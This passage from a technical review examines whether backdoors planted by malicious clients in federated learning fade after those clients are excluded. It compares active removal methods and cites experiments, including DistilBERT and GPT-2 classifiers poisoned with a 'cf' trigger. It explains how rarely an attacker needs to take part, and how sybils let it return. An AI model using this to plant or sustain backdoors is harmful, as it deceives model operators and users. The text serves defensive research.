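| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 88.9% | 18.7% |
| EMNIST, differing clients | 15% | 99.7% | 3.1% |
| EMNIST, differing clients | 45% | 100% | 11.1% |

Shadow learning also kept main-task accuracy above 99.5% on EMNIST with similar clients. The method works without knowing the exact target class, as long as the server can narrow it down a little. With 30% malicious clients, ASR stayed near zero even when nine of the ten digits were possible targets.

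However, shadow learning requires the server to see information from each client separately, and it works less well when that information is less detailed. When clients averaged over all their images instead of only those in the target class, ASR rose to between 57% and 74% on the differing EMNIST clients. Shadow learning also relies on repeated retraining instead of forgetting, so its success is not evidence that exclusion alone would work.

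### Why long-lived backdoors need so little access

Forgetting and leakage work against each other, and a simple model shows when leakage wins. Suppose benign training removes a fraction $\lambda$ of a backdoor's strength in each round. A poisoned update gets through with probability $q$ per round and adds strength $s$. The average strength then settles at

$$\bar{B} = \frac{q\,s}{\lambda}$$

Suppose a backdoor works reliably at a strength of 1, and an attacker gets one update through every 100 rounds on average, each adding 0.5. The backdoor's average strength is only 0.1 if benign training removes 5% of it per round, but 1 if benign training removes 0.5%. The attacker can therefore keep a slow-fading backdoor working with very few updates. Real updates won't add up so neatly, but speeding up forgetting still reduces the harm from each detection error.

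Experiments support the idea that an attacker who participates only rarely can still plant a backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), the paper that introduced edge-case backdoors, varied the attacker's participation from every round to once in 100 rounds. Less frequent participation slowed the planting, but even at very low frequencies the attacker eventually succeeded if training ran long enough.

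The same reasoning applies after an incomplete exclusion. If the server samples $m$ of $N$ clients per round and one attacker remains, the chance that it takes part at least once within $L$ rounds is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^{L}$$

With 1,000 clients and 10 selected per round, the attacker has a 1% chance of selection in each round. Over a backdoor lifespan of 50 rounds, its chance of being selected at least once is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Over 200 rounds it is about 87%. These chances rise quickly if several attackers remain.

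| Backdoor lifespan | 1 attacker left | 3 attackers left | 10 attackers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 rounds | 10% | 28% | 67% |
| 50 rounds | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 200 rounds | 87% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

A single attacker is less likely to be selected in a larger federation. With 8,000 clients and 10 selected per round, as in the Reddit experiments, the chance that the attacker is selected at least once is about 6% over 50 rounds and 22% over 200.

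One turn doesn't always restore a backdoor, especially if the server clips large updates. But an attacker who returns before the backdoor has faded only has to reinforce it, and even a backdoor that no longer works may be quick to relearn. Li and Dai's observation about second backdoors implies that an attacker the server missed could help sustain an excluded attacker's backdoor, even with a different trigger, provided both attackers use the same target label. They demonstrated the effect in centralised training, so its strength after a federated exclusion is uncertain.

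### Attackers who come back under another name

An attacker whose account is barred may be able to open another. Security researchers call fake identities under one attacker's control *sybils*. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), which introduced FoolsGold, points out that all clients have equal influence in the federated system it studies, so an attacker gains influence by adding identities. According to the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), two sybils were enough in one experiment to make a model read handwritten ones as sevens. In the table above, an attacker who replaces one barred account with ten new ones moves from the first column to the last.

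The most direct defence is to control who can register. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) assumes that an attacker can create any number of accounts, and its system admits only participants with an authorised identity. This is practical for hospitals that know one another but harder for a phone app with millions of users, where strict identity checks could also undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

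Another option is a probation period, which *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) proposes for open training runs where volunteers contribute computing power. Newcomers compute gradients as usual, but the other participants only check these gradients and leave them out of the average. A newcomer becomes trusted after enough of its gradients in a row pass the check. The probation should be long enough for the model to recover from an attack before the same attacker can earn trust again.

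When almost half the participants were malicious, a probation lasting 10% of total training time was more than three times as long as the longest recovery. When about 20% were malicious, 1% was enough. These figures don't transfer directly to backdoors, because they come from attacks that visibly worsen the training loss. A federated server would have to base the probation on how long a backdoor lasts, which it usually can't measure.

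The checks are also difficult to copy in federated learning. Volunteers train on publicly known batches, so others can recompute their gradients and catch any cheating. A federated client's data are private, so the server can't do this and must rely on the same imperfect detectors as before. An attacker could train honestly throughout probation and start poisoning afterwards.

### Honest clients excluded by mistake

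The same forgetting that weakens an attacker's backdoor can erase what an honest client taught the model if that client is excluded by mistake. *FedUP* tests this case by removing one honest client from a CIFAR-10 federation under a backdoor attack and comparing accuracy before and after.

| Data | Clients, before and after | Accuracy on removed client's images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
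| IID | 10 → 9 | 99% → 86% | 76% → 76% |
| IID | 20 → 19 | 98% → 83% | 75% → 74% |
| Non-IID (α = 1) | 10 → 9 | 91% → 80% | 75% → 74% |
| Non-IID (α = 1) | 20 → 19 | 87% → 82% | 75% → 73% |

Despite the large drop in accuracy on the client's own images, the model still classified them more accurately than the test images. Much of the drop may therefore come from forgetting memorised training images, which matters less than losing the ability to classify new ones. The method also set some of the model's weights to zero before two to five rounds of further training, so exclusion alone didn't cause the drop. Wei and colleagues found that, with nearly IID data, continued training alone removed almost none of an honest client's contribution.

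Neither result covers the most harmful case, in which the excluded client is the only one with a certain kind of data. The experiments on missing classes by Wei and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues suggest that the loss could be anywhere from slight to complete. The server may not notice the loss if its test data contain few examples of that kind.

*Attack of the Tails* comes closest to measuring how exclusion harms a client with unusual data. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client another 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from a single airline, WOW. The server used Krum, which accepts only the update closest to the others in each round. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected that honest client's updates as too different, and the global model classified the WOW planes poorly. Without a defence, results were more equal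 across clients, but the backdoor attack succeeded.

The researchers measured fairness by dividing the model's accuracy on the worst-served client's data by its accuracy on the best-served client's. Average accuracy can hide a large gap between clients. If a model is 90% accurate for 89 clients and 45% accurate for one, its average accuracy is 89.5%, but the ratio is only 0.5.

Krum discards more updates than a server that bars only a few suspects, but other detectors can also exclude honest clients. Sameera and colleagues' method removes "low-quality" updates as well as malicious ones, and either criterion could catch an honest client with unusual data. Yang and colleagues warn that mistaken removals lower accuracy and slow training, particularly with uneven (non-IID) data. Such data can therefore make wrongful exclusion both more likely and more harmful, and it also makes an excluded honest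 client's influence fade faster.

Wrongly excluding honest clients because they look unusual can also help the backdoor survive, since the server may lose data that would have made the model forget it. In another experiment in *Attack of the Tails*, the attacker labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, while ten honest clients also held pictures of Southwest planes. Krum never selected any of those ten. But the attack was weaker when honest clients held more correctly labelled examples of the attacker's unusual images, probably because training on them erased the backdoor.

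## Exclusion compared with retraining and active removal

An operator choosing between exclusion and a remedy that uses more resources needs to know what that remedy would remove that exclusion leaves behind. Researchers who propose a removal method often compare it only with retraining, so their results don't show what would have happened if the remaining clients had just kept training. Two studies that included this comparison got very different results.

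### Continued training alone

In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues trained image and text classifiers with ten clients. One client planted a backdoor and took part from the first round. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before that client was excluded and after each of three remedies. In the first, the other nine clients continued training. In the second, the server subtracted the attacker's past updates before the nine clients continued. In the third, the server retrained the model from the start without the attacker. Each figure is an average of five tests.

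| Task and network | Before exclusion | Continued training alone | Subtraction, then continued training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small network | 98.9% | 77.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Clothing images, VGG9 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 96.2% | 94.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 86.9% | 76.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 96.0% | 86.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
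| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 100% | 100% | 7.6% | 8.9% |

Continued training lowered ASR by 22 points at most and had no effect on the backdoor in the film-review classifier. Wu and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting is not an effective defence, but they don't say how many rounds the nine clients trained for. If they trained for only a few, an ASR of 94% would be compatible with the backdoor lifespans of a hundred rounds or more other researchers have measured. The attacker had also been active throughout training, and long attacks produce durable backdoors.

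Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from continued training in *NoT*. They trained a vision transformer on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. One of ten clients added a small pixel pattern to 80% of its images and labelled those images "airplane". After excluding that client, the researchers compared continued training with retraining and several active methods.

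| Method | Agreement with removed client's labels | Test accuracy | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 15.7% | 48.3% | 1.76 TB |
| Continued training alone | 23.2% | 47.9% | 1.74 TB |
| Weight negation (NoT) | 15.6% | 48.0% | 1.43 TB |
| FCU | 15.5% | 48.5% | 1.06 TB |
| MoDE | 30.8% | 45.5% | 1.76 TB |
| Gradient ascent by the removed client | 62.8% | 46.0% | 1.56 TB |

The first column of figures is the share of the removed client's images that the model labels as that client did, rather than ASR. A fifth of those images had no trigger. In a separate run where the removed client was honest, the same type of network still classified 94.2% of that client's images correctly after continued training. If the model here classified the untriggered images equally well, they would account for about 19 of the 23.2 points. The other 4 points would mean that it labelled only 5% or 6% of the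 triggered images as airplanes. The same calculation gives about 8% for the retrained model.

Continued training may therefore have removed this backdoor completely, and the gap of 7.5 points may come from ordinary images that the model still remembered. This is a rough estimate, and Khalil and colleagues don't report how well the backdoor worked before the exclusion, so it may already have been weak.

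The improvement took about 280 rounds, assuming the 1.74 terabytes came from nine clients each downloading and uploading the network's 86 million weights in every round. The original training took 300 rounds, so continued training saved almost nothing over retraining. With continued training, though, the operator has a working model throughout and may have planned to run those rounds anyway.

Some active methods removed less than continued training did, so an operator can't assume that active removal will work better. After gradient ascent, the model agreed with the removed client on 62.8% of that client's images, with a standard deviation of 30 points between runs. Even if the model got every untriggered image right, it must still have labelled more than half of the triggered ones "airplane" on average.

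Honest data behaved differently from the backdoor, as Wei and colleagues also found. When Khalil and colleagues removed an honest client from the Caltech-101 federation, the retrained model classified 48.3% of that client's images correctly, 46 points less than the model that continued training. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 2.8 points for a small convolutional network and 28.8 for ResNet-18. The small network had less to forget because it had never fitted its training data closely.

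### Why a converged model may forget slowly

Khalil and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for slow forgetting, which is that a converged model has little left to learn and so barely moves. They measure forgetting by the gap between the loss on the data to be forgotten and the loss on the retained data. Suppose this gap has to change by $\Delta$, and that it can change by at most $S$ for each unit of distance the weights move. If training for a time $t$ lowers the retained loss by $D$, the weights move a distance of at most $\sqrt{tD}$. The gap can then change by at most $S\sqrt{tD}$, which gives a minimum time:

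$$t \ge \frac{\Delta^2}{S^2 D}$$

This version omits a term for the randomness of training, which their measurements suggest is small. With a converged model, $D$ is close to zero, so the minimum time is long. Damaging the model first makes $D$ larger. If the possible fall in the loss grows from 0.01 to 1 and nothing else changes, the minimum time shrinks by a factor of 100.

Their method, NoT, causes this damage by multiplying the weights of one early layer by −1. Suppose a unit in that layer normally computes 6 and passes on only positive values. After the negation, it computes −6 and passes on nothing. The later layers were trained on the original signals, so the model performs badly when those signals change this much. Further training, using only the retained clients' data, then has to change many weights to restore performance.

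The formula predicts the direction of the effect but estimates its size poorly. For the small network on CIFAR-10, it gave a minimum computation about 65 times larger for continued training than for negation, but in the experiment continued training used only a third more computation. Under the formula, backdoors can also fade faster than honest data, because $S$ can be larger when the removed client's data differ strongly from everyone else's.

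### Subtracting the attacker's updates

If the server has recorded what each client contributed, it can try to take the attacker's contribution out again. Wu and colleagues do this in two steps. The server first subtracts the attacker's share of every past average from the final model $w_K$. With $N$ equally weighted clients and an attacker $i$, this gives

$$w' = w_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Delta_{t,i}$$

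The server only needs to store one running total per client, but it has to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

Subtraction alone reduced ASR to between 0% and 5.6%, but it ruined most of the image classifiers. Accuracy dropped from 99.7% to 11.2% on traffic signs and to between 27% and 37% on CIFAR-10. A classifier this damaged would show almost no learned behaviour, so its low ASR is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

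The damage occurs because benign clients' training has already undone much of what the attacker added. Suppose that in each round the attacker adds 0.08 to a weight and benign training removes a fifth of the weight's excess over its proper value. The excess settles at 0.4, where the two effects balance. After 50 rounds, the attacker's updates add up to 4.0. Subtracting that total moves the weight to 3.6 below its proper value, nine times as far off as before.

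Wu and colleagues argue that subtracting the attacker's updates is guaranteed to remove the backdoor because only those updates contain it. That doesn't follow, because benign clients trained from a model that already contained the backdoor. Their updates may have weakened it, as in this example, or strengthened it, as pictures of real birds seemed to do in the *Chameleon* experiments.

The second step repairs the damage by distillation, with the damaged model learning to imitate the original's answers to unlabelled inputs:

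$$L = T^2\,\text{KL}\big(\sigma(z_{old}/T),\ \sigma(z_{new}/T)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a model's raw class scores, and $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes those probabilities more even, so the damaged model also learns which wrong classes the original model gave relatively high probability.

The original model still contains the backdoor, but it behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so distillation on those inputs does not transfer the backdoor. After distillation, ASR was between 0% and 7.5%, and accuracy was at most half a point below the retrained model's. On MNIST, the method still worked when the trigger appeared in up to 10% of the inputs used for distillation.

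Wu and colleagues also distilled the original model into a network with random initial weights, without subtraction. The resulting ASR was between 0.2% and 14.7%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6 to 11 points lower than with subtraction. This suggests that the backdoor disappears mainly because the network relearns its task from clean inputs, and that subtraction helps by leaving a better starting point than random weights.

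### Reversing the attacker's training

Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, have the departing client undo its own training. Normal training lowers the loss on a client's data, so this client raises it instead:

1. The client subtracts its own latest model from the global one to estimate the average of the other clients' models. This average is the reference model, $w_{ref}$.
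2. Starting from $w_{ref}$, it takes steps of *gradient ascent*, which move the weights in the direction that increases the loss on its data.
3. If a step takes the model further than a distance $\delta$ from $w_{ref}$, the client moves it back to that limit.
4. The client sends the result to the server, and the remaining clients continue training from it.

With $P$ for the move in step 3 and $F_i$ for the client's loss, each update is

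$$w \to P\big(w + \eta\,\nabla F_i(w)\big)$$

The distance limit is needed because the loss has no maximum. Without it, the client could keep raising the loss until the model was no better than a random one.

In the five-client MNIST experiment, one round of ordinary training after this reversal gave a model with 95.3% clean accuracy and 11.4% backdoor accuracy. Retraining took more than five rounds to do as well. To reach 98.13% clean accuracy, the clients sent 167 megabytes with this method and 453 with retraining. Halimi and colleagues didn't test continued training without the reversal, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reversal contributed.

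This method suits a hospital that wants to withdraw its data, but it is dangerous when the departing client is an attacker. Only the departing client has the data needed for the ascent, and an attacker has no reason to carry it out honestly. It could refuse or send back a model with a stronger backdoor. In the second case, every remaining client would start training from the attacker's model, which is worse than just excluding the attacker.

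### Pruning the weights that differ

*FedUP* works without the attacker's cooperation, but it requires a list of malicious clients and the models that all clients sent in the last round before removal. The server compares the malicious models with the benign ones to find weights that are large and differ strongly between the two groups. It sets these weights to zero in selected layers, and the remaining clients then train for a few rounds to repair the model.

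Suppose benign clients set one weight to 0.3 on average and malicious clients set it to 0.9, while another weight averages 0.02 in one group and 0.03 in the other. The first weight is a much better candidate for removal because it differs more between the groups. Choosing the largest weights in the malicious models without comparing them with the benign models worked less well, because many large weights also serve the main task. Pruning every layer would make the model unstable.

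Relying on a single round saves storage but could create a weakness. If an attacker planted its backdoor earlier and trained honestly in that last round, its model would be much like the other clients' models, and comparing them would reveal little even though the global model still contained the backdoor. Neurotoxin might also be harder to find this way, since it puts the backdoor in weights that benign clients barely change, and those weights may not be large.

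An attacker might also trigger active removal repeatedly, so that the model keeps losing useful knowledge and never converges. For this reason, *FedUP* limits how often removal can run. Exclusion doesn't carry the same risk because it never damages the model directly, although the federation could still lose an honest client to a false accusation.

### Counter-updates

A counter-update is designed to oppose what the excluded client taught the model. Zhao and colleagues use adversarial updates of this kind to recover poisoned models. *HermesHFL* (Sun, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how such an update can avoid disrupting the other clients. The system fine-tunes language models through intermediate servers, but the main idea applies to any federation.

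The departing client first computes a gradient-ascent update $d$. The system then removes any part of $d$ that points along the remaining clients' updates. If $e_1, \dots, e_R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover those updates, the result is

$$d' = d - \sum_{k=1}^{R}\langle d, e_k\rangle\, e_k$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the ascent update is (3, 4), and the remaining clients change only the first weight. The projection leaves (0, 4). The system then scales this to (0, 5) to match the original update's length, and averages it with the other updates using a reduced coefficient.

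The projection complements passive forgetting. Where benign training already works against the backdoor, the ascent update points the same way as the benign updates, so the projection removes that component and lets the remaining clients' training counter that part of the backdoor. It keeps the component orthogonal to benign training, which targets the part of the backdoor that exclusion alone would leave in place.

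Like Halimi and colleagues' method, this version relies on the departing client to cooperate, so an attacker could sabotage it. The server does at least average the counter-update with the other clients' updates instead of using it as the new starting point.

### What the later training contributes

Ordinary training usually follows the active step, so some of the improvement that researchers credit to their method could come from passive forgetting. Wu and colleagues separate the two effects. In their first table above, continued training left the CIFAR-10 backdoor in VGG16 at 94.3%, but the same kind of training after subtraction left it at 0.6%. Passive forgetting therefore explains very little of the improvement in that case. The training after subtraction mainly restored accuracy, from 32.9% to 84.3%.

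In the Caltech-101 experiment, passive forgetting may explain most of the fall in the model's agreement with the malicious client. If the original model agreed with that client on nearly all its training images, as it did with the other clients, continued training accounted for about 91% of the fall to the retrained model's level. When Khalil and colleagues removed honest data, replacing one layer's weights with random values or adding noise to them worked about as well as continued training alone, so damaging the model doesn't necessarily improve forgetting.

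Sun and colleagues' backdoor test seems at first to strongly support exclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with low-rank adapters to sort bank customers' questions into four categories. One of the ten clients added the letters "cf" sixteen times to each of its 200 examples and gave them all the same label. Removal took place in round 2.

| Condition | ASR in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
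| Client removed, may return later | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Client removed permanently ("NoRejoin") | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Model retrained | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Client kept | 97.3% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues describe "NoRejoin" as permanently excluding the client after unlearning, so it doesn't test exclusion alone. It doesn't roll the model back to an earlier state, and only the retraining condition resets the model. ASR reached zero in the same round as the active removal step, so passive forgetting had little time to contribute.

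The high ASR in the last row doesn't show what exclusion alone would have achieved either, because that client could still reinforce its backdoor. The experiment didn't test a client that leaves without any counter-update. It does show that active removal can work within a round and that the backdoor did not return over the next three rounds.

Retraining achieved the same ASR as HermesHFL and similar accuracy in the tests without a backdoor, but it took 2.5 to 3.3 times as long. An operator who can't trust the departing client might still prefer to retrain.

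Which clients take part in later training also matters. In one of Sun and colleagues' larger experiments, every removal strategy happened to select the same four clients in round 4. Only 2.5% of those clients' news articles were sports stories, compared with 25% of the test set, and accuracy fell. It recovered in the next round, when clients with more sports stories took part.

A server could use the same effect deliberately after an exclusion. If it suspected that the attacker had relabelled cars as birds, it could favour clients with many pictures of cars. The *Chameleon* results suggest that this would make the backdoor fade sooner, while favouring clients with many pictures of birds might make it last longer. But the server would need to know which classes were involved and how many examples of each its clients held, and clients can misreport those numbers.

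### Does exclusion suffice?

Liu and Papadimitratos argue in *FedTrident* that excluding a malicious car is not enough, because its updates have already corrupted the global model by the time the server bars it. They therefore add an active unlearning step. They are right that exclusion itself does not repair the model, but whether a separate step is needed depends on how quickly ordinary training would repair it.

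Their own attack should be one of the easier ones to forget, because honest cars' correctly labelled pictures contradict the flipped labels. Wu and colleagues' backdoors had artificial triggers, so the persistence of those backdoors doesn't show that flipped labels would last as long.

The argument is stronger when people are already using the model. A car that mistakes a badly damaged road for a smooth one could cause an accident before the error fades. An operator might then reasonably choose active removal or withdraw the model, even if it expects passive forgetting to work eventually.

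The evidence doesn't support active removal in every case, because backdoors often fade by themselves and a badly tuned intervention can leave more of the backdoor than continued training would. Either way, it makes sense to exclude suspected clients first, since active removal achieves little if the attacker can immediately restore what the server has removed.

### Erased or only suppressed

A backdoor that has stopped working may still be easy to restore. One way to check is to train the recovered model and a clean model on the same poisoned data and compare how long each takes to learn the backdoor. Using French's idea of savings, the saving is

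$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{training needed by the recovered model}}{\text{training needed by a clean model}}$$

A saving of zero means that the recovered model learns the backdoor no faster than a clean one. Sha and colleagues' recovered model needed two passes through poisoned data, compared with seven for a clean model, which is a saving of about 70%. Its backdoor had therefore been mostly suppressed rather than erased, even though the ASR was low.

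*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also found that, after a range of defences, models with a low attack success rate quickly relearned their backdoors from very few poisoned examples. The study used centralised training and active defences, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of excluding clients in federated learning. But continued training usually changes a model less than those defences do, so it probably leaves at least as many traces of the backdoor.

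Khalil and colleagues found indirect evidence of such traces by comparing the activity inside their networks. In a small convolutional network, weight negation followed by training produced internal signals much like those of a retrained model. Continued training alone left the network more like the original. This shows that a network can lose a behaviour without its internal activity changing as it would under retraining. The resemblance to the original doesn't prove that a backdoor remains, since most of what the original contained was useful.

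Backdoors can also come back with no attacker present, as in the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. To test for erasure, researchers could wait until the model's ASR matches that of the retrained reference, then send identical poisoned updates to both. If the model that the excluded client had helped train relearned the backdoor in fewer rounds, an attacker who returned under a new name would have the same advantage.

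### When nobody knows the trigger

All these tests need the trigger, which the operator of a real system usually doesn't have. If an operator tries a trigger on 100 images and it never works, the true ASR for that trigger is probably below about 3%, but ASR could still be high for a different shape, a different phrase or a natural feature that nobody thought to try.

Even an operator who knows part of the trigger may not be able to tell whether the backdoor is gone. Wu and colleagues tested an attack in which four clients each planted one piece of a larger pattern in a digit classifier. After they removed the second client's contribution, its piece no longer triggered the backdoor, but all four pieces together still did. They had to remove at least two clients' contributions before the combined pattern stopped working. An operator who removed only the second client's contribution and tested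 only its piece would have wrongly declared the model safe.

Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign images to a different class, on the theory that a backdoor creates a shortcut. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it lowered ASR by 95.9 points on MNIST but by only 5.0 on clothing images. BaEraser, which recovers the trigger with a generative model and removes it with gradient ascent, lowered ASR by at least 91 points on all three datasets in the comparison. The triggers in both cases were small pixel patterns. A search for small patterns may miss a backdoor triggered by a natural feature, such as a racing stripe.

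Sun and colleagues consider removal complete when the model's predictions on the departing client's data have changed by more than a set amount. Damage to the model can also change its predictions this much, and the size of the change doesn't show whether the new predictions resemble those of a model trained without the client. Romandini and colleagues' definition of complete removal requires this comparison, but the operator would have to retrain the model to make it.

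An operator could plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy of the federation, exclude the client that planted it and record how long the backdoor lasts. This would measure forgetting with the federation's own architecture and settings, and with its own data if real clients took part. But the attacker's backdoor might last much longer, especially if the attacker had designed it to survive exclusion.
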